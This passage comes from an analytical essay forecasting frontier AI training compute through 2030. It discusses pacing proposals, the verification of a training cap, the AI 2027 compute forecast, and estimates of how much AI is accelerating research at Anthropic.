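The most prominent proposal comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who co-authored the 2018 study of compute trends. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued in September that AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors faster than developers could make them safe. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with China. Pacing, he wrote, does not mean halting training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a law that would include a speed limit on using AI to improve AI.

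The law would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It has also moved more than 100 staff to safety work, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

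None of this limits FLOP. A run that starts six weeks late can be just as large, or larger, because more chips will have arrived by then. The 2030 figure changes only if delays add up enough to push a run into the following year. Suppose the law required a 90-day wait once a year from 2027 to 2030, and developers could make no progress on the next run while they waited. The waits would total about a year, so if compute grows 5× a year, the largest run of 2030 would be a fifth as large. In practice developers would keep building clusters and testing ideas with older models, so I would expect a delay of a few months at most.

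The law's prospects are also poor for now. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably to the first essay, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic. Karpf agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially at the suggestion of the company that is winning.

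*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given country may build AI above a specified level of capability. The group's earlier plan put an international agreement first, but it now thinks domestic regulation may be a better place to start. A capability limit could stop a large training run, or it could restrict methods without limiting compute.

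### Checking a cap on training

A cap on training FLOP would have a far larger effect than anything above. If the US and China agreed to ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, the largest run of 2030 would be a hundredth of the size Epoch AI projects. The stock of chips might shrink much less, since developers could still use them to serve customers.

Such a cap would be hard to check from outside, so inspectors would need to see records of what the chips were doing. A 90-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 160,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilization with 8-bit numbers. Inspectors could find a site that size by satellite, as Cottier and Bye did at Horinger, but the top of their interval for Horinger is four times the bottom. Inspectors also could not tell from the cooling towers whether the site was training a model or answering users' questions. A developer could also use smaller sites by running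 half as many chips for twice as long or dividing the run among several locations.

This is why Amodei proposes placing evaluators inside the companies as a first step. Like bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee, they would have access similar to an employee's, and they could report a run that broke the rules. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and a White House accord has recommended similar steps for the industry. China has not accepted any comparable measures.

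Talks between the US and Chinese governments have not covered compute. After a summit in September, Axios reported that the two countries would start a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. When the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, but Voice of America did not find it in any written statement from the talks. Export controls make a deal harder to reach, since Amodei wants to keep them while asking China to cooperate on safety.

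For an agreement to take effect before 2029, negotiators would have to settle on a limit and an inspection system within about two years, starting from almost nothing. That seems unlikely without a serious accident. A cap is therefore best treated as a small chance of a very large cut. Averaging it with the likelier outcomes in a forecast would hide both how unlikely the cap is and how large the cut would be.

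## Automated AI research and the AI 2027 compute forecast

An international cap could hold compute far below its trend. Compute would most plausibly grow faster than the trend if AI systems did AI research, since they could earn their developers more money and might also speed up chip production. The best-known forecast built on this idea is *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and far surpasses human experts by the end of the year. The world has since added chips somewhat faster than the scenario assumed, and research at Anthropic has sped up. But most ways of turning faster research into more chips would take until about 2030.

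### The forecast and the results so far

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, projects that the world's stock of AI compute will grow about 2.25× a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. It reaches this rate by assuming that computing per unit of chip area grows 1.35× a year and that the chip area produced grows 1.65× a year. Packaging and memory lines would double their raw capacity each year, but newer chips would be harder to make, which would cancel part of the gain. The leading company's share of the world's compute would also grow 1.5× a year, so its own compute would grow 3.4× a year.

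| | Forecast | Current estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2024 (million H100-equivalents) | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 | 20 |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 | 53 (trend) |
| Leading company's average compute in 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 1 | about 1 (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's compute costs in 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's revenue in 2026 | $45 billion | about $50 billion (Anthropic) |
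| Power capacity of all AI data centers in 2026 | 29 GW | a little over 40 GW |
| Largest training run by February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (largest known) |

By these figures the stock grew about 2.8× a year in 2025 and 2026, compared with 2.2× in the forecast. If the trend holds, the world will pass 100 million H100-equivalents around the end of August 2027, four months earlier than forecast. Revenue is also slightly ahead, but only because Anthropic overtook OpenAI, the company Dean used as a model. OpenAI's annualized revenue had just passed $40 billion in August, according to a Financial Times report quoted by Willison (2026), so its full-year revenue will probably fall short of $45 billion.

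The forecast did worst on training runs. Dean predicted that the leading company would finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in May 2025 and one of 4 × 10²⁷ in February 2026. In February 2026, the largest known model was still Grok 4, trained with an eighth of the compute predicted for that month. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reached a similar conclusion about their own scenario. They judged compute growth to be mostly on pace, but thought no leading company had trained anything substantially larger than GPT-4.5. They estimated that progress across all the quantities they checked had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised that estimate to 75%.

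Developers therefore had roughly as much compute as the scenario projected, but chose not to put it into one enormous model. Forecasting the largest training run requires forecasting how companies will divide their chips, and automated research would change that division more than any other part of the forecast.

### How the scenario divides its compute

Dean calls the following split a best guess. It applies to the leading company.

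| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 4% |

In the forecast, a company whose AI systems do all its research uses only 6% of its compute to run them (Dean's summary gives 5% to 10%), because each copy needs very little. Dean imagines a large inference chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory. A model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 5 terabytes at 4 bits each, and about 11 terabytes are left for the text that each copy is working on, enough for 440 copies. The chip must read all 16 terabytes to write one token for every copy. It reads 720 terabytes a second, so each copy writes 45 tokens a second. A thousand such chips could run 440,000 copies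 at that speed, or about 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second if each model were spread over ten chips.

By the end of 2027, the scenario's company has ten thousand of these chips and a much smaller model that is at least as capable. It runs 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second. Running more would only take chips from the experiments that test the copies' ideas, which get 35% of the company's compute. Because total compute is also growing, experiments end up with about 22 times their average compute in 2026.

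In the AI 2027 scenario, automated research slows growth in the largest model's training compute, the quantity that most extrapolations to 2030 are about. That compute grows about 5× a year up to March 2027. From then until December it rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 2.5× a year, because the company keeps improving one model and starts no large pretraining run. Halving training's share of compute would delay a run of a given size by five to nine months, depending on how fast compute grows.

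The 2024 column is doubtful, however. Epoch AI found that experiments used most of OpenAI's research compute that year, whereas Dean gives them a tenth as much compute as training runs. Serving customers used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, well above the 30% in the forecast. If experiments already have a large share, a company cannot multiply that share by six in a year. It would have to buy more chips or turn customers away.

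### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the most direct published measure of automation. The company estimates that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The paper also proposes two other measures, which track how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute.

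*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured AI involvement in its research. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from a general instruction and a person only supervises. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, but it at least collaborated on more than 90% of it.

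A company's own model is a questionable judge of its own contribution, even when one copy checks another. The sharp rise may also partly reflect the scale. If Claude improved steadily at many similar tasks, it would go from collaborating to leading on many of them at about the same time.

The share of tasks that Claude leads also doesn't measure its share of progress. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude reduced that time to zero while everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. In practice Claude also speeds up tasks it doesn't lead, but the slowest remaining step still limits the pace of research. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

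Respondents to a May survey by METR (2026) said that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 and its speed by 3. They put the value multiplier at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected it to reach 2.5 by March 2027. METR gives some tentative reasons to think these estimates are too high.

### How much faster research has become

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index.

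Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable choices in the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer gives 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR guesses AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

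Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The choice of index may also matter. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, which depends more on mathematics. One would expect Anthropic to have improved fastest at coding.

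Even so, the speed-up is large enough to matter for Anthropic's safety policy. The policy has a threshold for AI that makes progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks the company has already met it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

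On 10 November, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts, mainly because of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI is speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be, roughly the result of attributing 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up to AI. That would put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They then estimate when there will be a superhuman AI researcher, an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it.

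| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gain per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's older model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

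All the forecasters now expect this to happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and they put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35% to 65%. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several rely on less than a year of data from one company. If the 1.4-fold figure for all developers is more accurate, AI's contribution would be about a 1.3-fold speed-up.

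The group's recent record also calls for caution. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added AI companies' revenue and AI's effect on programmers' speed to the group's forecasting methods, and the forecast dates hardly moved. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November below 4%. Either something surprising happened in three months or METR's estimate is too high, and the published evidence doesn't show which.

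### Whether experiments limit automated research

An AI system doing research can think of ideas much faster than a person, but it needs chips to test them. The more progress depends on experiments, the less a company gains from adding researchers, whether human or AI. The forecasters mostly agree on this but differ on how large the effect is.

They can be compared by how much faster researchers would have to work to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates about 5 times, and gives about 8 times for the AI Futures Project's model. Anthropic had argued that doubling progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the approximately fourfold gain it observed. If progress is proportional to research labor raised to some power, each estimate implies an exponent. The last two columns use that exponent to calculate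 how a fourfold and a thousandfold increase in labor would affect progress.

| Source | Labor needed to double progress | Exponent | Progress with 4× labor | Progress with 1,000× labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5× | 0.43 | 1.8× | 20× |
| AI Futures Project's model | 8× | 0.33 | 1.6× | 10× |
| Anthropic | 40× | 0.19 | 1.3× | 4× |

If Anthropic's staff are four times as productive, Redwood Research's exponent gives a speed-up very close to METR's, and Anthropic's exponent gives one well below it. The estimates are fairly close for today's gains but diverge when AI replaces researchers altogether, and those in the right-hand column may still be too high. If progress strictly requires experiments, adding labor cannot push it past a certain limit.

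Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's 80% leaves out a response by the company. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI makes researchers *K* times as productive. Each extra chip for experiments is then more useful, because researchers have more good ideas to test. If chip prices haven't changed, the company should keep adding chips until the value of one more falls back to its old level, which happens when research compute has also grown *K*-fold. Progress is then *K* times as fast, but on a logarithmic scale AI labor accounts for only 55% of the gain and compute for the other 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI labor and 36% to compute.

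The result depends heavily on the assumption about cost. Anthropic paid extra for compute at short notice in 2026, and every chip it moves to research could have earned money from customers. By the same formula, if each doubling of research compute made the next chip 2.5 times as expensive, the company would add few chips and AI labor would get about 80% of the joint credit. The price of a GPU-hour rose only about 30% in the first months of 2026, so the truth probably lies between the two cases, though lost customer revenue may have been a much larger cost.

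METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration within the next year, according to Lorica. That fits Tadepalli's account as long as Anthropic can keep buying chips. The finding would be much less reassuring for 2029, when the world's compute may be growing half as fast. In the basic model used by the study of time horizons under a compute slowdown, better algorithms depend entirely on compute for experiments, so a chip shortage would slow algorithmic progress as well as compute growth.

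### What automation could add to physical compute

Better algorithms achieve more with each FLOP, so forecasters often use a measure called effective compute, the number of FLOP multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If effective compute normally grew tenfold a year, progress at 1.7 times the usual pace would make it grow fiftyfold. The extra growth would not appear in a count of training FLOP. A developer could therefore have far more capable models in 2030 than the compute trend suggests, even if its training runs were below the trend.

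The quickest way for AI to increase the FLOP count of training runs is to use existing hardware more efficiently. AI agents already write much of the code that runs on accelerators. If they raised utilization from 40% to 60%, every training run could use 50% more compute on the same chips. This gain could come within months, but only once, and it equals about three months of growth at 5× a year.

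Money is the route with the most potential. Epoch AI's GATE model, which Ege Erdil and colleagues published in 2025, models this route across the whole economy. Effective compute determines how much of the world's work AI can do, automation raises output, and part of that output pays for more chips and better algorithms. In such a model, the optimal level of AI investment soon exceeds a tenth of world output, or more than $11 trillion a year, about 15 times what the four largest buyers plan to spend in 2026. But that level is optimal for investors who know that AI will automate most work, and actual investors were lowering their expectations in November.

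Revenue would change their minds. Epoch AI says growth in a maturing industry is usually expected to fall from 3× a year to 2×, then to 50% and eventually to 20% or 30%. Coding agents upset that expectation in 2026. A superhuman AI researcher would be a much bigger step, although a company might at first keep it for its own research and sell less of it, as in the AI 2027 scenario.

If the money arrives in 2028, AI companies could buy existing factory output almost at once by outbidding phone and PC makers for wafers and memory. Dean estimates that AI chips used about 3% of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023 and would use at most about 40% by 2027. If AI companies bought all the rest, AI chip output could rise 2.5-fold, provided that packaging and memory kept up. Factories ordered in 2028 would mostly affect output in 2030 and later because they take so long to build.

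Without a surge of that kind, even the AI 2027 forecast implies a slowdown. Dean expected wafer supply to limit growth in chip production to about 1.25× a year after 2027. If chips also improved 1.35× a year, new capacity would grow 1.7× a year, and the world would have about 660 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2030, close to the 640 million it would have if spending stayed flat after 2027. Starting from today's higher trend gives about 900 million, which is less than half of the 2.2 billion on the trend line.

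AI could also help to design chips and run factories. Dean expected only a small gain by the end of 2027, when the average new chip would be 2.4 times as efficient as an H100, compared with 2.2 times on the ordinary trend. That 9% gain equals about five weeks of growth at 2.5× a year. Manufacturing may offer a larger gain. Dean assumed that the growing difficulty of making chips reduces output by a factor of 1.2 each year, mostly through defects and changes to production lines. If AI removed that loss completely, output would be about 1.7 times as high after three years.

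Timing limits the effect of any improvement. The table assumes that AI doubles the compute per dollar of chips, through better designs or manufacturing, while spending stays flat after 2027.

| Doubling takes effect | Stock at the end of 2030 (million H100-equivalents) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 640 | |
| Start of 2030 | 870 | 36% |
| Start of 2029 | 1,030 | 61% |

The middle row is more realistic even if superhuman researchers arrive on the AI Futures Project's schedule, because a chip design finished in early 2028 would still have to go through test production, corrections and months of manufacturing. A new manufacturing process normally takes five to seven years to develop, and AI would have to cut that time by more than half to make a difference by 2030.

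AI can do less to speed up construction. It can shorten planning and paperwork, but developers mostly wait for equipment, grid connections and electricians. According to The Decoder, Anthropic describes a scenario in which shortages of energy and chips stall progress, but considers it unlikely because it sees no flattening so far.

### Whether better algorithms reduce the need for chips

Faster research could also reduce demand for chips. If a new method lets a model do the same work with a tenth of the compute, customers need a tenth as many chips to do it. The usual reply is that customers will give the model more work once it is cheaper to run, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox.

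Which effect wins depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose efficiency improves by a factor *a* and the price falls in proportion. If use grows by *a* to the power ε, where ε is the price elasticity of demand, then

compute needed = a^(ε − 1) × compute needed before

With a tenfold improvement, the need for compute falls by two thirds if the elasticity is 0.5, stays the same if it is 1, and triples if it is 1.5.

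So far, demand has grown enough to offset the savings, since chip sales have kept rising while the cost of running a model of fixed ability has fallen steeply. But models also became much better over the same period, so lower costs alone might not have raised demand enough. The near-saturation that SemiAnalysis sees in AI coding suggests that elasticity for this existing use is near or below 1, and that new uses will still be needed to keep demand growing.

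Training is different because a developer can use any saving to build a better model, and competitors will do so if it doesn't. Substitution still happens, as GPT-5's smaller pretraining run shows, but OpenAI's total compute kept growing that year. The AI 2027 scenario is a more extreme case. In it, the leading company doubles its compute during 2027 even as its best model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion.
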